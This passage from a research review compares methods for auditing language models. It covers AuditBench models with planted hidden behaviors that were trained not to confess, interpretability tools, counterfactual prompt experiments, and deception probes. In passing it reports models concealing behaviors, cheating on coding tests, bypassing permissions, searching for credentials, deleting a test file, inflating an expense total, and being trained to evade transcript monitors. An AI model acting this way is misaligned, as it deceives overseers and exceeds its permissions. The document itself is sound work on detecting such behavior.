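One of the annotators' findings is especially hard to trust. They reported that the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models often made up facts, with accuracies of 71.3 and 72.0 percent. But the judge was instructed to use only the texts provided, so it had little basis for deciding whether most facts were true.

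The choice of evaluator can change which method looks better. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used SAE features and LLM summaries to describe how a model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a strategy game based on negotiation. They showed LLM judges two excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a finding as a hint. The hint significantly improved the judges' accuracy for 26 of 29 findings from grouped SAE features, but for only 3 of 14 from LLM summaries. But three human experts rated the two kinds of finding about equally helpful, giving the SAE findings 0.85 and the summaries 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

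The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which disadvantaged the LLM summaries because the summaries often described strategies that developed over a whole game. When 32 volunteers took a similar test, one SAE finding raised their accuracy by 52 points and another lowered it by 28. An expert's opinion that a finding is helpful is therefore weak evidence that people can use it.

### Checking one judge with another

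Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, measured how well LLM judges resist misleading cues. They gave nine models exam questions with known answers and added one of four cues: a claim that most people had chosen a particular wrong answer, an expert's endorsement of it, the user's opinion in favor of it, or an irrelevant passage. They report accuracies from 0.505, for DeepSeek-V3 with the expert cue, to 0.970, for Kimi-K2.5 with the irrelevant passage, though their full results include 0.454 for Qwen2.5-7B with the expert cue. They don't report accuracy without the cues, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the cues caused.

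They then had a second model read the first one's reasoning and give the final answer. The table shows accuracy over 200 questions for each cue.

| First judge → checker | Majority | Expert | Irrelevant passage | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-72B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
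| Qwen2.5-72B → GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Kimi-K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a checker from the same family recovers only part of the loss. Their main evidence is the expert cue, where accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.740 with a Qwen checker and to 0.828 with GPT-4o. But the two pairs differ in more than family, because Qwen2.5-72B is the checker in one and the first judge in the other. GPT-4o also scored 0.780 on these questions by itself, so much of the improvement may come from letting a better judge decide.

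A checker from another family often made the results worse. Wang and colleagues tried five checkers with four cues, and in 13 of the 20 combinations accuracy was lower than for Qwen2.5-72B alone, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise. With the majority cue, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.875 alone but 0.400 when it checked Qwen's reasoning. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with bias. Under the published instructions, checkers choose between A and B, but many of the exam questions have more options. This mismatch could have caused errors if the researchers used the instructions unchanged.

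A judge's own resistance to a cue is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will correct another judge. Wang and colleagues got better results by choosing a checker for each cue, based partly on how the checkers performed on half of the questions. On the other half, average accuracy was 0.884, compared with 0.824 when GPT-4o checked everything and 0.805 with no checker. But this procedure requires knowing which cue is present, and an auditor looking for unexpected differences between two models usually won't know what is misleading the judge.

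## Planted behaviors: thirteen sets of tools on the same 56 models

Both diffing methods missed the assumption about female users, but that was one planted behavior in one model. *AuditBench* allows a much broader comparison because it applies thirteen sets of auditing tools to the same 56 models, all with known planted behaviors.

*AuditBench* follows the 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained that model to exploit the biases of a reward model (a system that scores a model's answers during training) and to conceal this aim. Success on one model is weak evidence about which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* uses an AI investigator to audit all 56 models.

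### Fourteen behaviors, each in four versions

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 transcripts of an assistant displaying the behavior and 3,000 transcripts of ordinary conversations. They trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model in which evaluators had observed the behavior. During an audit, every model plays the part of PRISM-4.

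*AuditBench* then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker tried to extract admissions, and another model rewrote the replies so that they revealed nothing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the rewritten replies as training examples, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. According to the launch post, KTO reduced the share of test prompts on which models confessed from about 51 percent to about 2 percent for models trained on documents, and from about 9 percent to about 1 percent for models trained on transcripts.

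The original KTO models had an unplanted fault. They sometimes finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message, because about 11 percent of the pairs in their training data had a user's message where the assistant's should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the current figures differ slightly from those in the launch post, which gave about 37 percent for plain chat.

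### The investigator and its tools

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In every configuration it could chat with the target and change the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether any described the planted behavior. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

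Black-box tools use only the text the target produces. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion, it continues raw text with no chat format. Each of these three also had a scaffolded version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. The remaining black-box tool provided summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through invented scenarios.

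White-box tools read or change the target's activations. There were five: sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words.

The scoring rewards finding the behavior and doesn't penalize false accusations. The investigator's instructions correctly stated that every model had a planted behavior, and nine of its ten guesses could be wrong without penalty. The success rates are therefore detection rates without a matching false positive rate. The sandbagging game was stricter in this respect because it included benign models.

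### Success rates and training methods

Plain chat succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three scaffolded tools did best, with 58.0 percent for text completion, 53.2 percent for user sampling and 51.6 percent for prefilling. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, so they added nothing to plain chat. Petri summaries lowered the rate to 30.9 percent.

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs after SFT and 82.6 percent after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, so it must have averaged only about 31 percent on the models trained on transcripts. The tool has a model continue raw text, and the models trained on documents learned about their behaviors from text in that form. Its success may therefore depend partly on how the researchers planted the behaviors,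 and it may do less well on a behavior that a model did not learn from documents describing it.

The success of the white-box tools also depended on the training method. The table shows the difference between the average success rate of all five white-box tools and that of plain chat.

| Planted with | Trained against confession with | Difference from plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
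| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

These differences nearly cancel out, so white-box tools appear to make no difference in an overall average. That average includes steering the model toward honesty, which succeeded in only 22.3 percent of runs, 13 points below plain chat, so the other four white-box tools averaged about 3 points above plain chat. On the models with documents and SFT, those four averaged about 11 points above it.

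Models trained on transcripts and KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on them, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A difference that small could easily be chance, since each configuration had only 224 runs on these models.

### Different tools find different behaviors

Two tools with similar averages can succeed on different behaviors.

| Behavior | Models | Plain chat | With an added tool |
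|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | All four versions | 17 of 64 runs | Petri summaries: 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that could help users harm animals | All four versions | 60 of 64 | Petri summaries: 37 of 64 |
| Opposes AI regulation | Documents, SFT | 1 of 16 | SAE features: 8 of 16; activation oracle: 14; scaffolded prefilling: 15; scaffolded text completion: 15 |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback | Documents, SFT; transcripts, SFT | Rarely found | Scaffolded user sampling: 15 of 16; 14 of 16 |

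Petri summaries more than doubled the investigator's detection of one of the first two behaviors and cut its detection of the other by more than a third. These effects nearly cancel out in the combined totals, where the investigator succeeded in 78 of 128 runs with the summaries and 77 of 128 without them.

The SAE gave the investigator a useful lead. The active features had labels about AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked the model about AI policy until it revealed a bias against regulation. But the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including this one, so the SAE and the activation oracle may do less well on a new model. Two black-box tools did at least as well as the SAE on this model.

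None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find the favoritism toward Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling did, because when the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented people who worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare how the target treated employees of different AI companies.

### Why good evidence often went unused

The researchers also tested the tools without the investigator. They showed a tool's output to a judge that knew the planted behavior and asked whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the investigator's success rate. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

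The investigator often made poor use of good tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With the plain version, it succeeded only about 15 percent of the time on the behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in models trained on documents. When it could prefill replies, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

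Noisy tools also distracted the investigator. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as in plain-chat runs. In half of those runs, it used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which isn't among the 14 behaviors. This helps explain how it could miss a behavior that it almost always found by chatting. Running the two audits separately and pooling their guesses would avoid the problem. The pooled guesses would identify each behavior at least as often as the better audit does alone (64 percent of the time for deference and 94 percent for animals), but there would be twenty guesses instead of ten.

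The investigator sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to work out what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers the tests expect. For this model, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries of another model described it becoming more enthusiastic over a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

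Some of the gap may come from the judge already knowing what the model does. A feature about programming formats looks like a strong clue to a judge who knows that the model cheats on programming tests, even if the judge is told to think like an auditor who doesn't. The investigator's ability matters too, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might use the same evidence better.

### Confessions to faults the models did not have

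Honesty steering did so badly partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator saw that the steered and normal replies differed and spent its time on false leads.

The way the researchers built the steering direction may explain these confessions. They used a single pair of conversations in which a parenting adviser has instructions to play down serious concerns about children. When a user asks whether it is designed to do this, it says yes in the honest version and no in the dishonest one. The direction is the difference between the activations at the end of the two replies. It could represent honesty, but it could also represent saying yes or admitting to a bad purpose. If it represents either of those, pushing a model along it might produce a confession even when the model has nothing to confess. A second pair, in which the honest answer is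 a denial, would help separate these explanations.

Direct questions can have the same effect without steering. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a Llama model with no planted behavior to name its goal. In 9 percent of its answers, it described a goal that matched the wish to make users emotionally attached that had been planted in other models, and 6.5 percent matched the planted bias toward self-promotion. Such invented goals only waste the investigator's time on a benchmark where every model has a planted behavior, but they could lead to a false accusation in a real audit.

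### Later methods on the same models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe what it had learned. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new version of that model and ask it to describe its behaviors.

With this tool, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best white-box tool. The comparison figures seem to predate the retraining of the KTO models. Scaffolded text completion now scores 58.0 percent, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared, but confirming this would require testing both tools on the same versions of the models.

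The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. But it also tended to describe behaviors from its own training that the audited model didn't have. *AuditBench* can't measure how serious this is, because it has no models without a planted behavior.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 game, which had learned dozens of habits that exploit a reward model. Its answers disclosed 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. They never disclosed the hidden objective, which was to score well with a reward model, so an auditor would have had to infer it from the habits.

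Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of Llama on the outputs of 14 *AuditBench* models, hoping the copies would learn the behavior before they learned to hide it. When asked directly, the copies revealed the behavior in 65 percent of answers on average, compared with 22 percent for the originals. The 65 percent figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the stage of training at which each copy revealed the behavior most often. The method worked less well on KTO models, which may no longer be able to describe their own behavior.

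*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses training as a test, as the blue team did in the sandbagging game. The researchers trained seven of the smaller *AuditBench* models, which are versions of Qwen3-14B, on 200 examples each of a behavior related to the planted one, and did the same with the original Qwen3-14B. When only 10 to 20 percent of the trainable weights could change, the models with planted behaviors learned much more of the new behavior than the original did. When too few weights could change, neither the planted models nor the original learned it, and the difference between them also disappeared when all the weights could change.

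With this method, the auditor doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behavior but must have some idea of what the behavior is. Kane and colleagues used only models that clearly displayed their planted behavior, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What the results imply about white-box tools

Researchers disagree about how much these results count against white-box auditing. The models were trained not to confess in response to prompts or prefilled replies, which are black-box techniques. One might expect this training to weaken black-box tools and leave the activations as informative as before, giving white-box tools an unusually good chance to win. White-box tools still did worse than the best black-box tools, and on the KTO models worse than plain chat, which is substantial evidence against the current white-box tools.

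The *AuditBench* results are weaker evidence against white-box methods in general, because the paper tested only five of the many possible ways to use a model's internals. But researchers have already put considerable effort into such methods, so the results are also some reason to expect less from the next attempt.

The tools also differed in both the kind of access and the amount of help they gave the investigator, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Black-box tools were no better than plain chat until they had a helper model to write prompts. The investigator could give that helper a hint and get up to 100 responses on a subject it suspected, but the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for what the later training added. A fairer test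 would let the investigator choose the subject and then read the model's activations on many prompts about it.

White-box tools may be most useful when a model can't or won't explain itself. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make decisions by a hidden rule and varied whether they explained those decisions truthfully. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Some white-box methods helped when the explanations were missing or false. *AuditBench* models rarely confess to their planted behaviors, but many display them, so an investigator can often identify the behavior without a confession or access to activations.

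Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy or hard to read from activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They trained models with the same behavior to show it about equally often, which *AuditBench* did not do. White-box tools still did much better on some versions than on others. They often did worst when the researchers had built the behavior into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behavior would arise. This suggests that the usual planting methods can make white-box tools look better than they are.

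But planting can also make the tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those whose general abilities had suffered less. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. The training method affects both, so the damage itself may not make the lens work worse. If it does, a tool that fails on a damaged model could still work on an undamaged one.

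These biases run in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger for the *AuditBench* models.

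## Causes of behavior: interpretability tools against counterfactual experiments

Researchers can avoid the biases of planted behaviors by studying ones that nobody planted, but then they have no record of the cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) find the cause by experiment. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behavior in a model's replies to ordinary prompts, edits the prompts, and measures whether the behavior changes. They then test whether tools that read activations help predict the effects of these edits.

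### From an odd reply to a tested cause

CHIVE has four steps. It first collects 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the investigator, then reads the replies, flags unexpected behavior, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain animation code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 replies.

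In the third step, the investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies for each edit, and has another model count how many show the behavior. The investigator usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments. The table shows some from the Gemma case.

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
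| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Replacing the names max and min with neutral ones nearly eliminated Gemma's error, while removing the surrounding code did not reduce it. The investigator concluded that the names had caused the error. In the last step, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The judge is a separate run of the same model as the investigator, so it may overlook the same problems.

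### Measured outcomes as ground truth

An explanation can pass this review and still be partly wrong. In the report on Gemma, the investigator rejects the idea that the model was avoiding criticism of the user's code, yet asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't treat the explanations as ground truth and use only the measured effects of the edits.

They turn each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a specific edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, such as the 44-point effect of asking for bugs. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

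The gap between 15 and 50 points makes the labels less sensitive to noise. With 30 replies before the edit and 30 after it, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of at most 13 points, so an edit with no effect would seem to change the rate by 50 points in only about one experiment in 10,000. CHIVE also introduces a small bias by measuring the original rate on the same replies in which it found the behavior. If the behavior happened to be unusually common in those replies, its rate would seem to fall after any edit, though rarely by as much as 50 points.

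These experiments establish which part of the prompt caused a behavior. They don't identify the computation inside the model that connects the two.

### The transcript-only baseline

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Its score without any other information is the transcript-only baseline. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

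For each call to the oracle, the predictor chose part of the transcript and asked a question about its activations. For each call to the NLA or SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens. The NLA returned a description of the activation at each token, and the SAE returned the top 15 active features with their labels. The predictor could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would amount to running the experiment.

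The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, for Opus and two other predictors.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. Giving Opus more calls or more tokens per call made no significant difference.

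The test was probably large enough to detect all but a slight benefit. In the same paper, comparisons between predictors on a similar number of claims have 95 percent confidence intervals of about ±0.02. Poor use of the tools is a less likely explanation here than in *AuditBench*, where the investigator was a small model. The researchers include developers of both activation oracles and NLAs. They revised the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve them.

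### Descriptions without the causal link

The tools did help with some claims. In the randomNum case, an NLA description read "likely generating a random integer between min and max". As Karvonen and colleagues explain in a blog post about the paper, the description helped the predictor recognize that the parameter names were misleading Gemma.

In other cases, a plausible description led the predictor to the wrong answer. In one, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 56 percent probability that changing the default would change Gemma's choice. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 32 percent. But changing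 the default stopped Gemma from looking up xqc, so Gemma had been copying the name from the prompt.

More often, the descriptions omitted the connection the predictor needed. They almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but not that one caused the other. An LLM judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's output for three of the 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Reading every token in the transcripts, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to just 1.2 percent.

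Weaker hints were common, appearing for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. They contained some information about whether a claim was true, but nearly all of it was already in the transcript. The frequency of hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding hint frequency to the transcript-only predictor improved its AUROC by 0.001.

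The predictor also seems to have treated a missing causal statement as evidence that there was no cause. When the NLA changed the predictor's answer, the predictor usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones, which lowered its overall accuracy by about 2 points. By Bayes' rule, the missing statement should barely have changed its estimates, because the NLA omits the causal link for more than 99 percent of the edits that do matter.

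### What a tool adds to the transcript

The improvement over the transcript-only baseline measures how much information a tool adds. A tool can give accurate answers and still add nothing if a reader could have worked them out from the transcript.

Some earlier tests of tools that describe a model's activations in words did not show whether the answers came from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, re-examined tests that ask for facts such as a country's currency. One tool, a model trained to answer questions about activations, was right 64 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 61 percent for Ministral 8B. Given only the text, the same models scored 64 and 68 percent. In tests where the describing model knew facts that the target model didn't, it often presented its own knowledge as information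 from the activations.

Another argument for these tools is that they suggest explanations to test, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this argument on four case studies from the original NLA paper. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA helped the researchers trace this to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA paper. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, and researchers who know the answer may hint at it when they describe the behavior. But the result suggests that auditors often need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them.

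The tools may do better on planted behaviors because planting leaves signs that natural behaviors lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations in ways that reveal the subject. When a model hides a secret word, for example, an auditor can look in the activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. That strategy can't find the cause of Gemma's error, because the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt.

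Gradients, which estimate how much a decision would change if each part of the input changed slightly, may be better at finding causes. *Pando* also tested them on models trained to follow hidden decision rules. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, an agent with only ten example decisions predicted others with 75.0 percent accuracy. Basic gradients raised this to 77.9 percent and a refined version to 79.7 percent, while SAE features left it at 74.9 percent. The gradients tracked which inputs drove the decision, but the other tools mostly reflected which inputs were present and what values they had. The NLA had much the same limitation in the CHIVE test. However, the gains from gradients are modest and come from planted rules. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients on natural behaviors.

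### Asking the model

An auditor could also ask the model to explain itself, or read its written reasoning. In one CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies, so the show's position had mattered far more than the reasoning suggested.

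Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the measured outcomes to predict how edits would change its own behavior. It became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, it predicted Qwen's behavior just as well as Qwen did. Qwen's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had information about itself that an outsider lacked.

Training models to give explanations in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong.

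### Claims about what a model believed

CHIVE tests the interpretability tools in cases where auditors have little need for them. A full investigation costs about $2, so anyone who can edit the prompt and collect new replies can measure an effect directly. In its system cards, Anthropic mostly uses the tools on questions that no simple experiment can answer. Karvonen and colleagues consider in their blog post why the tools might work better on those questions.

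Most of the behaviors CHIVE finds are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer representation in the activations. CHIVE provides no evidence for this, and the interpretability tools' failure on simple behaviors is not encouraging.

System cards also tend to make claims about what a model believed rather than what caused its action. One card states that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such claims often contain an unstated counterfactual. The card's statement is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it considered doing so illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and their results suggest that activation readings are limited evidence for it.

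The reply is convincing when a belief is offered as an explanation or an excuse, but less so when the belief matters in itself. If a model knew that its cleanup code was hiding misbehavior, auditors would want to know that even if the model's knowledge didn't affect its behavior. CHIVE doesn't test whether the tools identify beliefs correctly.

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, writes in a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the test was fair and left him less confident in the tools, but he thinks they are most useful where behavioral tests are very hard to run. For example, it is difficult to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone, so auditors can't easily test whether it held back only because it suspected a test. CHIVE doesn't rule out that the tools help in such cases. But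 auditors don't know the correct answers there either, so they have to base their trust in the tools on tests where the answers are known.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" or what in its context drove its decisions. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's first account relied on what Claude had written about its beliefs. Anthropic later conceded that those statements did not justify such strong claims, and based its revised account on evidence including resampled transcripts and an analysis of activations. A transcript is therefore not a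 reliable record of what the model believed, but it is a baseline for measuring what a tool adds.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that auditors separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tool revealed. Most case studies in system cards don't make this comparison. Two of Anthropic's NLA findings show why it matters. In the case of the deleted test file, a reader of the transcript could have suspected that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader, because the system prompt discussed its reward. The prompt gave no such clue in the case of Claude Opus 5's inflated expense total, so the NLA reading is more likely to have added information there. Anthropic would still need an experiment to find out whether thoughts of a grader caused the omission.

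## What a disagreement between methods does and does not show

Outside evidence settled most of the conflicts between methods in the eight cases. The table lists one conflict from each case and its most likely source.

| Case | Conflicting results | What settled it | Likeliest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: Chilean surnames | The forced test found status associations in seven of eight models; decisions showed no meaningful gap in five | Equivalence tests, for those five models | The tests measure different things; for two other models, too little data |
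| Latent knowledge: AI authorship | Probes separated AI texts from human ones; the models' answers were mostly near chance or reversed | Known authorship, and word counts that did as well as the probes | The methods measure different things, and the probes could rely on wording (a confound) |
| Hidden capability: Cedar | Transcripts looked clean; the deception probe gave high scores | The red team's records, and training on one demonstration | A gap in what transcripts can reveal |
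| Deception: agents' reports | A judge found false claims in 37 runs; at the strictest threshold, the probe caught 7 of them | Nothing, because the judge also supplied the answer key | The threshold |
| Awareness of testing: Claude Mythos Preview | The NLA flagged 6.8 percent of turns; the model mentioned a test in 1.1 percent; only 0.3 percent overlapped | Nothing | The methods measure different things, and the NLA read one token per turn |
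| Model differences: retrained Qwen | LLM annotators reported much shorter replies; the SAE pipeline did not | A count of tokens | A gap in what SAE features cover |
| Planted behaviors: deference to users | Plain chat found it in 17 of 64 runs; chat with Petri summaries found it in 41 | Training records | A gap in what plain chat covers |
| Causes: the Twitch streamer | NLA descriptions suggested the streamer's fame; the transcript suggested a default value in the prompt | Editing the prompt | Descriptions name concepts, and the question was about a cause |

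Nobody settled any of these conflicts by counting the methods on each side. Even training records are less conclusive than they seem, because the models in *AuditBench* still have whatever quirks the original Llama model had. A guess that the benchmark marks as wrong may therefore describe a real fault.

### Telling the sources apart

When two methods measure different things, both results can be correct, and more data won't make them agree. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a system directory for credentials. Anthropic had linked an SAE feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" to such actions, but both amplifying and suppressing the feature made the search less common. The researchers resolved the conflict by counting refusals separately. When they amplified the feature, the model more often called the task unsafe and refused, and when they suppressed it, the model tried ordinary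 means without considering the search. The feature's activity showed what accompanied the behavior, while steering showed the effect of changing the feature.

If a method's only fault is its threshold, its scores will still rank the cases correctly. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models judge whether the German chat messages were written by AI and rate their confidence. No model identified more than 16 percent of the AI messages, although two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written them. These verdicts don't show how differently the models ranked the messages. The confidence ratings from Opus had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, which is worse than chance, so a different threshold would help Opus but not GPT-5.4 Mini.

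To find a gap in coverage, an auditor can test the method that found nothing on a known case of the same kind. Transcript reading failed this test on Cedar, partly because Taylor and colleagues let the red team train its models against transcript-based methods but not against activation-based detectors. A developer who trained against probes instead might produce the opposite conflict, with suspicious transcripts and low probe scores.

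Sometimes a test never creates the situation it is supposed to cover. Zhang and colleagues scheduled a message from an authority figure for turn 15 in each of 24 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro received it in only three, because the agent often finished before turn 15. Honest reports in the other 21 tasks are no evidence of how the agent responds to authority.

Researchers can expose a confound by changing the suspected cue and the property separately. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an article on AI-text detectors, describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues on English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. Adding AI assistance made the detectors more likely to classify the essays as human-written. The detectors must therefore have been responding to a feature of the style that can change independently of who wrote the text.

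A conflict caused by a small sample tends to shrink as the sample grows. GPT-5.4 Mini failed the equivalence test in the surname study because its confidence interval was too wide. In an earlier exploratory study, Abdullah X had given the same model 2,000 prompts about academic selection and found a gap of 0.004 standard deviations (p = 0.928). These figures imply a 90 percent confidence interval of about −0.07 to +0.08, which is inside the limit of 0.10. For academic selection, at least, the failure was probably due to too little data.

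### What two results are worth together

Suppose 5 percent of models have a hidden property. A behavioral test detects 60 percent of them (a sensitivity of 0.60) and clears 95 percent of the models without it (a specificity of 0.95). A probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose also that the two methods' errors are independent, so among models without the property, a false alarm from one method doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from the other, and the same is true of misses among models with the property.

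Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each result. If the probe is positive and the test is negative, the odds are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.80 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.95) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of 15 percent. The table shows all four outcomes for 20,000 models, of which 1,000 have the property. The last two columns assume that both methods wrongly flag the same 3 percent of benign models, instead of the 0.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. Each method's own error rates stay the same.

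| Result | Models with the property | Benign models, independent errors | Probability of the property | Benign models, shared false alarms | Probability of the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 480 | 95 | 83% | 570 | 46% |
| Only the probe positive | 320 | 1,805 | 15% | 1,330 | 19% |
| Only the test positive | 120 | 855 | 12% | 380 | 24% |
| Neither positive | 80 | 16,245 | 0.5% | 16,720 | 0.5% |

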